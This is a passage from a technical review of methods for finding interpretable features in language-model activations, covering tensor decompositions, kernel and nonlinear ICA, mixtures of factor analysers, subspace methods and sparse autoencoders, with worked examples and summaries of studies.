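The computation is reliable because it uses ordinary matrix decompositions, but A, B and C are not unique. Multiplying A by any invertible matrix S and the core by S⁻¹ along the same axis leaves the reconstructed array unchanged. Higher-order SVD chooses one solution by making the patterns on each axis perpendicular and ordering them by size. As with PCA, nothing guarantees that these patterns match the features. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors in a Tucker decomposition can't be interpreted directly.

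The running example shows the problem on all three axes.

| Axis | Higher-order SVD | True features |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Directions at 52.2° and −37.8° | 0° and 60° |
| Token | Each pattern correlates 0.95 with one feature and 0.30 with the other, ignoring signs | z₁ and z₂ |
| Condition | Strength changes by a factor of 1.15 or −0.87 | 2 and 1 |

A researcher who took the last row literally would conclude that the instruction reversed the sign of a feature. No feature behaves like that.

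Higher-order SVD is better suited to comparing how many patterns each axis needs. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compared the axes of brain recordings arranged by neuron, experimental condition and time. Data from the primary visual cortex were simplest along the neuron axis, meaning that relatively few patterns across neurons could describe them, while data from the primary motor cortex were simplest along the condition axis. Idealised linear models produce the first result when the activity reflects external variables, and the second when it follows the population's own dynamics. How compact the data look can therefore depend on the axis along which they are unfolded, and a study that uses only one axis would miss the difference.

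### CP decomposition

CP decomposition removes the core. It writes the array as a sum of R terms, each of which combines one direction, one token pattern and one condition pattern:

T_{itk} ≈ Σ A_{ir} B_{tr} C_{kr}, summed over r = 1 to R.

Each term has rank one, like a matrix that is a single column times a single row. (The letters stand for "canonical polyadic". Other names for the same method are PARAFAC and tensor component analysis.) The running example already has this form, with R = 2:

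| Component | Direction | Token pattern | Strength in the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task variable | a₁ | z₁ | 1, 2 |
| Nuisance | a₂ | z₂ | 1, 1 |

Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, describe the decomposition as a joint factorisation of the slices. Every slice shares the same A and B, and only the strengths differ:

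X_k = A D_k Bᵀ,

where D_k is a diagonal matrix of the strengths in condition k.

With two conditions, this reduces to an eigenvalue problem. Look for the matrix M that turns the first slice into the second, so that X₂ = MX₁. If the columns of A are linearly independent, and so are those of B, then on the space that the write directions span

M = A D₂D₁⁻¹ A⁻¹.

So the eigenvectors of M are the write directions, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which the features' strengths change. In the running example M has to double a₁ and leave a₂ alone, which gives

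M = [[2, −0.58], [0, 1]].

Its eigenvectors lie at 0° and 60°, exactly as they should. Its left eigenvectors are the read vectors w = (1, −0.577) and (0, 1), up to scale. (Dynamic mode decomposition solves a similar eigenproblem, with the next token's activation in place of the second condition.)

This solution doesn't depend on the variances, the order of the tokens or the shapes of the distributions. It would be the same if z₁ and z₂ were both Gaussian, where ICA fails, or equally persistent, where slow feature analysis fails. The features may also be correlated. In the earlier variant where z₂ = z₁ + g, the other methods returned a write direction of 30° for z₁. If the instruction doubles only what z₁ contributes along a₁, CP still returns 0°. But if it also doubles the part of z₂ that comes from z₁, the two contributions change together and CP also returns 30°.

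The information comes from the pairing of the conditions. The nuisance here has the same strength in both, so we could subtract one activation from the other, which leaves z₁a₁. This is the method of contrast pairs from the section on measurement. CP still works when subtraction fails, for example if the instruction also raises the strength of the nuisance by a factor of 1.5. The difference between the activations is then z₁a₁ + 0.5z₂a₂, and its first principal component lies at 46.8°. M now has eigenvalues 2 and 1.5, but its eigenvectors are still at 0° and 60°.

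CP components have no natural order. If we sort them by overall size, the nuisance comes first, because its larger variance outweighs the task variable's greater strength in the second condition. If we sort them by how much their strength changes between conditions, the task variable comes first. Sorting by change therefore achieves ranked recovery, but only if the researcher has picked an instruction that affects the task variable more than other features.

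### When the components are unique

A single matrix X = ABᵀ has infinitely many factorisations, because we can replace A by AS and B by B(S⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix S. With several slices X_k = AD_kBᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D_k holds the strengths of the components in condition k, the same S has to work for every slice and keep every D_k diagonal. If the strengths vary enough between conditions, S can only reorder or rescale the components.

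Kruskal's condition makes this precise. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. For an array with three axes, an exact decomposition into R terms is unique up to order and scale if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

For the two features in the running example, the sum has to reach 6.

| Matrix | Only z₁ doubles | Both features double |
|---|---|---|
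| Write directions (A) | 2 | 2 |
| Token patterns (B) | 2 | 2 |
| Strengths (C) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 |

In the last column both features have strengths 1 and 2, so the two columns of C are identical. The second slice is then twice the first, and M is twice the identity matrix. Every direction is therefore an eigenvector, and CP can return any pair of independent directions in the plane. Adding conditions helps only if at least one of them changes the two features by different factors.

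Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a decomposition can be unique even when the sum is below the bound. The decomposition in this example is not unique, because the second slice contains no new information.

The condition requires k-rank, although Redman states it with ordinary rank. Take three features with independent write directions and token patterns, whose strengths in two conditions are (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The ordinary ranks of the directions, patterns and strengths are 3, 3 and 2, which sum to 8 and would satisfy the inequality. But the first two features change by the same factor between conditions, so we can mix them freely without affecting the fit. The k-rank of the strengths is only 1, which lowers the sum to 7, and the inequality correctly fails. The feature with strengths (1, 1) is still identifiable because no other feature changes by the same factor.

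This problem is likely to be common in language models. For example, an instruction about quotations may leave thousands of unrelated features unchanged. These features all have the same ratio of strengths, so CP can't separate them from one another. It can still separate them from a feature that responds to the instruction in its own way, which may be enough for a researcher interested in that feature.

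Unlike PCA and ICA, CP can find more components than the space has dimensions. Kurtosis could not locate the three features in the earlier example, whose write directions lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. Suppose we record the same tokens in three conditions, and the features' strengths vary across the conditions in linearly independent patterns. The k-ranks are then 2, 3 and 3, which add up to the required 8, so CP identifies all three write directions. Borsoi and colleagues cite newer results showing that, for a cubic array with I entries per axis, a typical decomposition can be unique with up to about I²/3 components.

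This property would be attractive if superposition is as common as many researchers think. However, as the first section showed, no linear projection can isolate one of three such features from a single activation in the plane. CP separates them by using the token's activations in all three conditions, six numbers in total. Someone who later has only one activation for a new token would know each feature's direction but couldn't read any of the features exactly with a projection.

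### Fitting the model

With noise or more than two conditions, no single matrix M will usually relate the slices exactly. The standard algorithm is alternating least squares:

1. Choose the number of components R, and fill B and C with random numbers.
2. Hold B and C fixed and find the best A. The model is linear in A, so ordinary least squares solves this step exactly.
3. Find the best B for the current A and C, then the best C for the current A and B.
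4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

No step of the algorithm can increase the error, but Redman notes that such methods can need many iterations and don't always reach the global minimum. Researchers therefore usually start from several random points and check whether the best fits contain the same components.

The number of components, R, is harder to choose than in PCA. Finding the smallest R that reproduces an array exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, people try several values and keep the smallest with an acceptable error.

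The choice of R also affects every component in CP, whereas PCA's first component stays the same however many others we keep. In the running example, the best single component has a direction of about 53°, which matches neither feature. The directions move to 0° and 60° only with R = 2. With too many components, the solution stops being unique, as Redman shows by splitting one component into several proportional copies that add up to the original.

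A more surprising difficulty is that a best fit may not exist. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, and write uuv for the array that combines u on two axes with v on the last. The array uuv + uvu + vuu needs three components. But two components can come as close to it as we like:

m(u + v/m)(u + v/m)(u + v/m) − m·uuu.

The relative error of this approximation is slightly more than 1/m. At m = 100 it is about 1 per cent, while each of the two components is about 58 times as large as the array they approximate. The components nearly cancel because they point in almost exactly opposite directions. An algorithm that fits two components to this array will make them grow without limit, and neither will represent anything in the data. Tarasov and colleagues note that arrays without a best fit fill a set of positive volume, so they are not rare exceptions.

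If the second condition rotates every activation in the plane by 90 degrees, M has no real eigenvectors, so no pair of real components can fit the data. Noise can also remove the real eigenvectors when two features change by similar factors. In the running example, an error of 0.05 in the lower-left entry of M turns the direction for z₁ by only 3 degrees. If the nuisance had grown by a factor of 1.9, the same error would make both eigenvalues complex, leaving no real eigenvectors.

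Two large components that nearly cancel are therefore a warning sign. Requiring the patterns to be non-negative, sparse or perpendicular often stabilises the fit, but the constraint has to suit the data. In the running example, the true directions are 60 degrees apart, so requiring them to be perpendicular would rule out the correct answer.

### Which token corresponds to which

CP assumes that entry t on the token axis refers to the same thing in every slice. This holds in the running example because the same text appears in both conditions. An instruction in front of the text shifts the tokens' positions, but the researcher can still match them by counting from the end of the instruction. The assumption can also hold for prompts built from a template. In "the capital of X is", the last token has the same role each time, and it falls at the same entry if the names have the same number of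 tokens or the researcher aligns the prompts at the end.

In natural text, the tenth token of one document is unrelated to the tenth token of another. Suppose 100 documents each mention a river once, and the model represents this with a single direction at the word itself. CP would need only one component for this feature if the word always occurred at position 12. If the word instead occurs at a different position in each document, the table of documents by positions has a single non-zero entry in each row, always in a different column. The table then has rank 100, so CP would need 100 components for the same feature.

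Neuroscientists align repeated trials to the stimulus, but the response may come slightly earlier or later. Williams, in *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data*, points out that even these small shifts create spurious dimensions in PCA. The effect should be larger in language models, whose prompts can differ by many tokens.

The start of the sequence does line up across documents. The massive activations at the first token are nearly the same vector each time, so one CP component fits them almost perfectly. Because the algorithm minimises squared error, it will use a component for them before it fits anything that depends on the meaning of the text.

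One way to use natural text without matching positions across documents is to make layers the third axis, since the same tokens appear at every layer. CP would then fit features that keep the same write direction and relative values across tokens while their strength changes from layer to layer. Redman's result that CP and dynamic mode decomposition can agree applies when the strength of each mode follows the powers λ, λ², λ³ and so on. CP allows any pattern of strengths, but it fails when a layer replaces a feature's direction with a new one.

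The other way is to stack covariance matrices instead of activations, giving a d × d × K array. With uncorrelated features, the covariances for the two conditions in the running example are a₁a₁ᵀ + 9a₂a₂ᵀ and 4a₁a₁ᵀ + 9a₂a₂ᵀ. Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives a matrix with eigenvalues 4 and 1 and eigenvectors at 0° and 60° again. Stacking covariances allows the two conditions to contain entirely different texts, such as news and fiction, as long as the features' variances change by different factors. Unlike stacking activations, it requires the features to be uncorrelated.

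### Tensor component analysis in neuroscience

Brain experiments suit CP well because they repeat the same trial many times. *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies CP to an array with axes for neurons, time within a trial, and trials. Each component has a weight for each neuron, a time course within the trial, and a strength for each trial. The time course captures activity that lasts fractions of a second, and the strengths can show learning over days. Averaging the trials before running PCA would have removed those slow changes.

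Williams and colleagues applied the method to activity from an artificial neural network, the prefrontal cortex of mice running through a maze and the motor cortex of monkeys learning to control a cursor through a brain-machine interface. In the maze data, some components separated the trials by where the mouse started, some by where it ended up and others by whether it received a reward. The method found these variables without labels, although the researchers needed the labels afterwards to recognise which component matched which variable.

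The experiment's design also helped CP a great deal. The trials shared a structure in time, and the start, the end and the reward varied independently enough between trials for the components to have different patterns of strength. Activations collected from web pages have neither advantage.

Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that a component with one fixed pattern per axis is too restrictive. Task-relevant activity may vary together across trials or over time without staying in a fixed set of directions, as when neurons fire in a sequence. Their method, sliceTCA, pairs a pattern on one axis with a matrix on the other two. For example, a component could have one strength per trial and any matrix of neurons by times. They applied it to three datasets, including recordings from primate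 motor cortex during reaching and from several brain regions in mice.

For language models, this suggests a component with one direction and a table of unconstrained values, one for each prompt and position. Such a component could represent the river feature wherever it appeared in each prompt. But a model made up only of these components is equivalent to an ordinary matrix factorisation of the dimension unfolding. The rotational freedom returns because letting the positions vary removes the constraint that made CP's directions unique.

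### Tests on language models

The most direct application to a language model's activations so far is a method for recognising adversarial prompts. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) collected activations from seven transformers and one state-space model, which keeps a running state instead of using attention. For each layer, they built an array of prompts by tokens by dimensions and fitted a CP decomposition with 20 components, which gave each prompt a strength on each component. They trained a simple classifier on these strengths, with labels, to separate adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. They did the same with the outputs of the attention blocks.

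Kadali and Papalexakis describe the resulting F1 scores as consistently high in all eight models, but they only plot the scores by layer and don't give numbers. The two kinds of prompts were already separable in early layers, which they take as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after the input. A simpler explanation is that the prompts contain different words. Word counts alone were enough to detect most concepts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, and probes were accurate even on an untrained model in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

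Prompt length is another possible explanation. An array needs the same number of tokens for every prompt, so shorter prompts must be padded or longer ones cut. If adversarial prompts tend to be longer, a component that responds to padding could separate the classes without representing anything about intent. Matching the two groups by length would rule this out.

The prompts are also ordinary text, so a given position in one prompt doesn't correspond to the same position in another. CP is therefore unlikely to have modelled what happens at particular tokens, and many components probably describe properties that extend over whole prompts. That may be enough for classification. The experiment tests span recovery, using a supervised classifier to check whether 20 numbers from the decomposition jointly carry information about the label. It doesn't show that any one component corresponds to adversarial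 intent, or that the tensor structure helped, because it includes no comparison with PCA or ICA at the same number of components.

To score a new prompt, Kadali and Papalexakis project its activations onto the 20 directions. These are write directions, so each projection also picks up the other features. The classifier can largely correct for this by combining all 20 projections, just as a probe on z₁ + 0.5z₂ and z₂ could recover z₁. But a single projection does not measure the strength of one component alone.

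Few other studies use tensors to interpret language models. Tarasov and colleagues divide the field into seven stages, from tokenisation to interpretability, and find that only tokenisation is less developed than interpretability. They discuss three substantial works on interpretability, none of which uses CP or Tucker decomposition to find features in a collection of activations.

| Work | What it represents with a tensor |
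|---|---|
| Bilinear MLPs | The weights of an MLP block without its usual nonlinearity, which a three-axis tensor describes exactly |
| PolySAE | Products of features, which it adds to an autoencoder's reconstruction |
| TensorLens | The whole transformer's computation on a given input, as a four-axis tensor |

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, decompose the training data instead of the model. They arrange the probabilities of token sequences in a tensor with one axis per position and extract its main patterns, which they also call modes. These modes are patterns in token sequences, not directions in activation space. Dropping the weakest modes gives a simplified distribution that keeps the dominant structure of the text, and they use this to study how the model's loss changes around its trained weights.

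There appears to be no study that tests whether CP or Tucker components recover task directions in a language model better than PCA or ICA. The argument for CP therefore rests on its mathematics and on results from neuroscience. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark would suit such a test, since many of its prompts follow templates and come in pairs that differ in a known way. The activations could be arranged by prompt, position and dimension, with the two members of each pair as a fourth axis. The benchmark's mask could then select among CP components just as it did among principal components. A fair comparison would also have to give PCA the differences within each pair, because otherwise an advantage for CP might come only from the pairing.

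## Nonlinear, local and overcomplete extensions

Of the methods so far, only CP decomposition can return more components than the activation space has dimensions, and it needs matched conditions to do so. All of them use the same axes for every token, and each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. But activations may encode a variable in the length of a vector, vary along different directions in different regions of the space, or contain more features than the space has dimensions. More flexible methods can handle these cases, but they usually allow more solutions that fit the data equally well.

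### Curved features and products of coordinates

Suppose a two-dimensional activation lies at distance 3 from the origin when a statement is true and at distance 1 when it is false, with a random angle in both cases. Every projection then has mean zero in both cases, and PCA's axes are arbitrary because the variance is the same in all directions. The squared length x₁² + x₂² separates the two cases perfectly. A linear method can find it if we add the products x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² as extra inputs, because the squared length is a weighted sum of these products but not of the original coordinates.

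Kernel PCA, which Bernhard Schölkopf, Alexander Smola and Klaus-Robert Müller introduced in the 1990s, runs PCA on such products without computing them. It uses a kernel k(x, y), which equals the dot product of the expanded versions of activations x and y. For products of two coordinates, the kernel is k(x, y) = (x · y)².

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of activations, which gives a table with n rows and n columns.
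2. Centre the table by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the table. Each one contains a component's scores for all n activations, up to scale.

In the example, this gives three components. Two have variance 10.25 and depend on the angle as well as the length. The third, with variance 8, is the squared length, so kernel PCA recovers the variable exactly but ranks it last.

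An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million pairwise products, which the kernel avoids computing. However, the kernel table has an entry for every pair of activations, or a trillion entries for a million activations, so researchers have to use a subsample. Kernel PCA's components are directions in the space of products, where most points correspond to no activation, so a researcher can't simply add one to the residual stream.

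Wiskott and Sejnowski's full version of slow feature analysis uses the same expansion. It computes all squares and products of the coordinates, then runs linear slow feature analysis on these terms and the original coordinates. For example, let e be a random sign at each token and let the activation be (z₁e, e), where z₁ is the task variable from the running example. Each coordinate is a series of coin flips. No projection is correlated with z₁, and every projection has a slowness value of 2. But the product of the two coordinates is z₁e² = z₁, which has a slowness value of 0.2, so the quadratic version finds it.

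For a language model such as Gemma 2 2B, the expansion turns 2,304 coordinates into about 2.7 million inputs. If the earlier formula for chance slowness also holds for products, we would need about 130 million tokens to keep the highest apparent autocorrelation of pure noise at 0.2, compared with about 115,000 for the linear method. Running PCA first and keeping 100 components would reduce the expansion to 5,150 inputs. But PCA may discard the variable we want, as it would in the original running example if we kept only one component.

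Products of slow variables also distort the ranking. If two slow variables are independent, the autocorrelation of their product is the product of their autocorrelations. Two variables with autocorrelations of 0.98 and 0.97 therefore produce a third output with 0.95, which ranks ahead of z₁ at 0.9. The experiment on Gemma found about 31 slow directions, and many of their 465 pairwise products could rank above a real but slightly faster variable.

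### Kernel dynamic mode decomposition

The Koopman operator gives a theoretical reason to expect that extra functions of the activation would help dynamic mode decomposition. In the one language-model test described earlier, they made it much worse. Kayal and Dashti used the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. They tried five bandwidths on five exam subjects, with and without whitening. The errors are fractions of the true state's length.

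| Method | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.1 times the usual choice | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Kernel, 0.25 times | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Kernel, 0.5 times | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| Kernel, usual choice | 5.66 | 5.60 |
| Kernel, 2 times | 11.83 | 4.66 |

Predicting a vector of zeros would give an error of 1, and six of the ten kernel settings had errors above that. Even the best setting had a much higher error than copying the previous layer, which gave 0.245.

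The pattern of errors suggests a problem with the kernel and its fitting more than with the data. When σ is much larger than the distances between activations, the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²), and centring turns this into x · y/σ². A very wide Gaussian kernel is therefore almost linear, and its error should approach that of the linear method. But without whitening, the error rose at every step. This could be a numerical problem, because a wide kernel makes all entries of the table close to 1, and such a table is nearly impossible to invert accurately. Adding a small constant to the diagonal helps, but the result then depends on the constant, and the comparison varies only the bandwidth and the whitening, not the constant.

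The narrowest bandwidth gave the lowest error. If the usual bandwidth is the median distance between activations, two activations at that distance have a similarity of about 10⁻²² under this kernel, so it can hardly generalise beyond very close neighbours.

Having only 3,600 pairs of states per subject may have made the task harder. If vector lengths differ greatly between layers, no single bandwidth suits them all. Attention also brings in information from other tokens, which no function of the current state can fully predict. The kernel's failure therefore doesn't show that the map between layers is linear. A fairer test would fit the kernel only to the linear method's errors, so that strong regularisation would return the linear prediction.

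### Nonlinear ICA has too many solutions

Nonlinear ICA replaces the matrix A in the linear model x = As with any smooth invertible function, x = f(s), and again looks for independent sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone can't determine the answer. For two coordinates, one can construct independent sources as follows:

- y₁ is the share of activations whose first coordinate is below x₁.
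- y₂ is the share of activations whose second coordinate is below x₂, counting only those with the same first coordinate.

For any continuous data, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁. It is therefore independent of y₁, even if the true sources are completely different from y₁ and y₂.

In the running example, suppose we add a little noise to z₁ to make its values continuous. Then y₁ ranks the tokens by z₁ + 0.5z₂, in which the nuisance contributes more variance than the task variable. Linear ICA would still recover z₁, because it doesn't allow this solution.

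The activation (z₁e, e) is an even simpler example. Its two coordinates are independent, but so are z₁ and e. Either pair could be the sources, and we can't tell which from the shuffled activations.

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result for models meant to find independent factors in images. For any set of independent continuous sources, infinitely many transformations mix every source with every other while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no reliable way to pick the good ones without labels. The random seed and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did.

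### Time or another variable can restore uniqueness

Token order settles the matter for (z₁e, e). As series over time, z₁ and e are independent. The coordinates z₁e and e are not, because multiplying them at two neighbouring tokens reveals whether z₁ has switched. Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2017, uses this kind of information:

1. Collect pairs of neighbouring activations, and an equal number of pairs matched at random.
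2. Train a network to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It must compare the activations one output at a time and add up the results, so it can't mix different outputs.
3. Use the trained network's outputs as the sources.

In the example, z₁ agrees in 95 per cent of real pairs and 50 per cent of random ones. The best classifier labels a pair real when z₁ agrees, which is correct 72.5 per cent of the time. To do this, the network has to compute z₁. But the proof doesn't cover sources whose dependence over time is Gaussian, which linear slow feature analysis can separate if their autocorrelations differ.

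An auxiliary variable u, such as the document or the layer, can take the place of time. The sources then need to be independent only when u is fixed, but their distributions must change with u. For d dimensions, a 2019 theorem by Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner requires 2d + 1 values of u that affect the sources in sufficiently different ways, which is 8,193 values for 4,096 dimensions. A large corpus has enough documents, but it is hard to check whether they differ in the required ways.

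Even when these conditions hold, the method determines each source only up to an invertible transformation of its values. A source also has no fixed write direction, because when f is curved, the effect of raising it depends on the current values of all the sources.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

A less radical option keeps linear directions but lets them differ between regions of activation space. *From Directions to Regions* does this with a mixture of factor analysers, which describes the activations as K overlapping Gaussian clouds. In region k,

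x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

The centroid μ_k is the middle of the region, and the R columns of W_k span the directions in which it mainly varies. The entries of z are independent Gaussians with variance one, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. Within the region the covariance is

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise. Training adjusts all these parameters to maximise the average of

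log p(x) = log Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k), summed over the regions,

where N is the Gaussian density and π_k is the share of activations in region k.

The running example fits this model almost perfectly. The task variable places each activation on one of two parallel lines, and the nuisance moves it along that line. If the model has two regions and one local direction, with a little noise so that the densities exist, the best fit has centroids a₁ and −a₁ and local direction a₂, so it recovers both write directions correctly.

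Whether training finds this fit depends on where it starts. The researchers took their initial centroids from k-means, which groups activations by distance. In the example, k-means would cut the cloud across its long axis and put the centroids on opposite sides of the origin, each about 2.4 from it, at roughly 57° and 237°. Their positions would therefore mostly reflect the nuisance.

The directions within a region have the same rotational freedom as whitened data. Replacing W_k with W_kQ, for any rotation Q, leaves C_k unchanged, so the model can identify a region's subspace but not the individual axes in it.

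The researchers trained mixtures of roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, on 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some regions covered broad themes such as film genres, and others covered a single word. One region in Llama centred on the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees and historic registers. Broader concepts such as emotions spanned several neighbouring regions.

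The localisation tests from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark used new, smaller mixtures fitted to the benchmark's training prompts. A trained mask of the same kind used for PCA then selected centroids and local directions. The table shows the percentage of interventions that had the predicted effect.

| Variable and model | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | Raw coordinates | Distributed alignment search |
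|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 70 | 72 | 86 | 70 | 84 |
| Country of a city, Gemma | 53 | 56 | 60 | 65 | 68 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 78 | 65 | 80 | 82 | 92 |
| Continent of a city, Llama | 74 | 71 | 82 | 78 | 81 |
| Country of a city, Llama | 54 | 58 | 63 | 60 | 64 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 74 | 66 | 71 | 75 | 92 |

The mixture clearly helped with cities, and on continents it slightly beat even the supervised method, distributed alignment search. For cities in Gemma, the centroids alone worked just as well, scoring 86 per cent on continents and 59 per cent on countries. On multiple choice, using only the centroids lowered accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent.

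The success with cities may come partly from the prompts. If every prompt is about a city, activations may group by continent, and 25 or 50 centroids could be enough to capture those groups. A mixture fitted to general text would be a stricter test. The mixture also gives the mask many candidate vectors. The largest setting for multiple choice, with 250 regions and 50 local directions in each, has 12,750 vectors, compared with at most 2,304 principal components in Gemma. The researchers tried four combinations of sizes per task and reported the best.

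They also steered the models with the large mixtures, by moving each activation part of the way to a centroid:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k.

In Gemma the median score was about twice that of autoencoder features, and in Llama about a third higher, though one of the two Llama layers did less well. In a separate test on one Gemma layer, adding a multiple of the centroid instead of moving towards it lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.124. But the two methods were tested on different concepts. The mixture was scored on producing the themes of its own regions, and the autoencoder on producing the concepts in its own features' descriptions, which may be harder to produce or less accurate.

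The interpretability comparison has a similar weakness. On average, interpretable parts made up 96 per cent of a mixture's decomposition by length, compared with 29 per cent for the autoencoders. The mixture splits each activation into just two parts, a centroid and a local offset. Annotators judged the offset by comparing nearby examples with distant ones, while a language model judged each autoencoder feature by whether its stored description fit the text. Because these standards differ, I would not read much into the size of the gap.

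### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the coordinates of the activation space rather than dividing the activations into regions, as a mixture does. They assume that features come in groups of mutually exclusive alternatives. For example, the previous word can be "the" or "a" but not both. Features in the same group can overlap without interfering, because only one is active at a time. Features from different groups can be active together, so keeping the groups in perpendicular subspaces would help a network avoid interference.

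To find these subspaces, neighbour distance minimisation rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. If x_n^(s) is block s of the rotated activation n, training chooses R to minimise

average over n of Σ_s min over m ≠ n of ‖x_n^(s) − x_m^(s)‖.

This is the distance to the nearest neighbour, computed separately in each block. Neighbours are close when a block contains a single group, because its points concentrate along a few lines, but mixing groups produces many more combinations and spreads the points out.

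The distances also relate the method to ICA. Smaller distances between neighbours in a block mean that the block has lower entropy. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them less dependent on one another. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic because the entropy formula uses the logarithm of the distance and their objective doesn't.

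With two blocks of one dimension each, the method reads z₁ exactly in the running example. All activations fall on two points when projected onto −30°, so the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero. But the blocks must be perpendicular, so the method can't return both write directions, which are at 0° and 60°. If z₁ were Gaussian, the method would return PCA's axes.

Nobody knows the right block sizes for a real model, so Huang and Hahn start with small equal blocks, usually of 32 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, and regularly estimate the mutual information between every pair. When a pair's mutual information relative to its combined size exceeds a threshold, they merge the two blocks and continue training.

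The first test of the method used a small network that compresses 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. The method found the two correct six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly. With 400 features in four groups, it came close but returned five subspaces instead of four, which the paper attributes to training getting stuck.

The main test uses tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small computes the answer. For example, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn ran the model on this sentence, replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value for the year 1701, and measured how far the probability of a valid answer fell. Replacing the activation in one 64-dimensional subspace lowered this probability by 30 percentage points, while no other replacement lowered it by more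 than 5.4.

They summarised five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all the effect.

| Subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| PCA, better of two orders | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Raw coordinates | 0.21 |

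Huang and Hahn chose their settings on these same tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. The 24 combinations they tried scored between 0.52 and 0.71, with a median of 0.63. Since 22 of them beat the best alternative, the selection doesn't explain the advantage. The choice of text also mattered, as the best score was only 0.61 with activations from a web corpus similar to GPT-2's training data.

They also applied the method to two larger models, using prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Qwen2.5 1.5B repeated the false claim about 60 per cent of the time. When they replaced the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those for an invented person, the model always repeated the claim, as if information about Planck's field were missing. Another subspace affected only the model's use of the claim in the prompt. PCA and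 random subspaces tended to affect both the model's recall of the fact and its use of the claim.

These experiments give good evidence that the subspaces correspond to things the model uses. But a subspace with 32 or more dimensions is much less specific than a direction. A yes-or-no variable needs only one dimension, so it would probably share its subspace with other information.

### Overcomplete ICA and sparse autoencoders

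Overcomplete ICA keeps the linear model x = As but allows more sources (m) than dimensions (d). A classical theorem guarantees that the write directions are still identifiable when no source is Gaussian and no two write directions are parallel.

Sixth-order statistics can locate the three features at 0°, 60° and 120° from the ICA section, which kurtosis could not. The sum of the sixth powers of the cosines of the angles between a direction and the three features is 1.03 along a feature and 0.84 halfway between two adjacent ones. Estimating sixth-order statistics takes far more data than estimating kurtosis, because the largest values dominate them even more.

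Knowing A is not enough to read the sources, because many values of s give the same x. One usually chooses the s that minimises

‖x − As‖² + λ Σ |s_j|.

The penalty on the right favours explanations with few active sources. Suppose the activation is (1, 0). Setting the feature at 0° to 1 reproduces it with a penalty of λ. Setting the features at 60° and 120° to 1 and −1 also reproduces it, but the penalty is 2λ.

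The same rule can give the wrong answer when features occur together. Activating the features at 0° and 120° produces the same activation as the feature at 60° alone, and the penalty favours the single feature. If each feature is independently active on 1 per cent of tokens, the rule misreads about 1 per cent of the tokens that look like the feature at 60° alone. If each is active on 30 per cent, it misreads 30 per cent of them. Using sparsity to identify the active features therefore relies on overlapping features rarely occurring together.

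Sparse autoencoders, which Barez and colleagues trace back to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, replace the search for s with a single step. The standard version computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j.

The rows of W_e are read vectors and the columns of W_d are write directions. The columns have length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_d.

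The encoder is fast but limited. As the first section showed, no linear projection can isolate one of three features in a plane. Subtracting a threshold solves this if only one feature is active at a time and its value is always 0 or 1. If the features vary in strength, a threshold that removes the interference also distorts their values.

When features are always active, the penalty itself can favour the wrong directions. In the running example, if reconstruction is perfect and each direction has an opposite partner so that f can represent negative values, the penalty depends only on the directions.

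| Directions in the dictionary | Average penalty, in units of λ |
|---|---|
| True write directions, 0° and 60° | 3.39 |
| Perpendicular directions, −30° and 60° | 3.29 |
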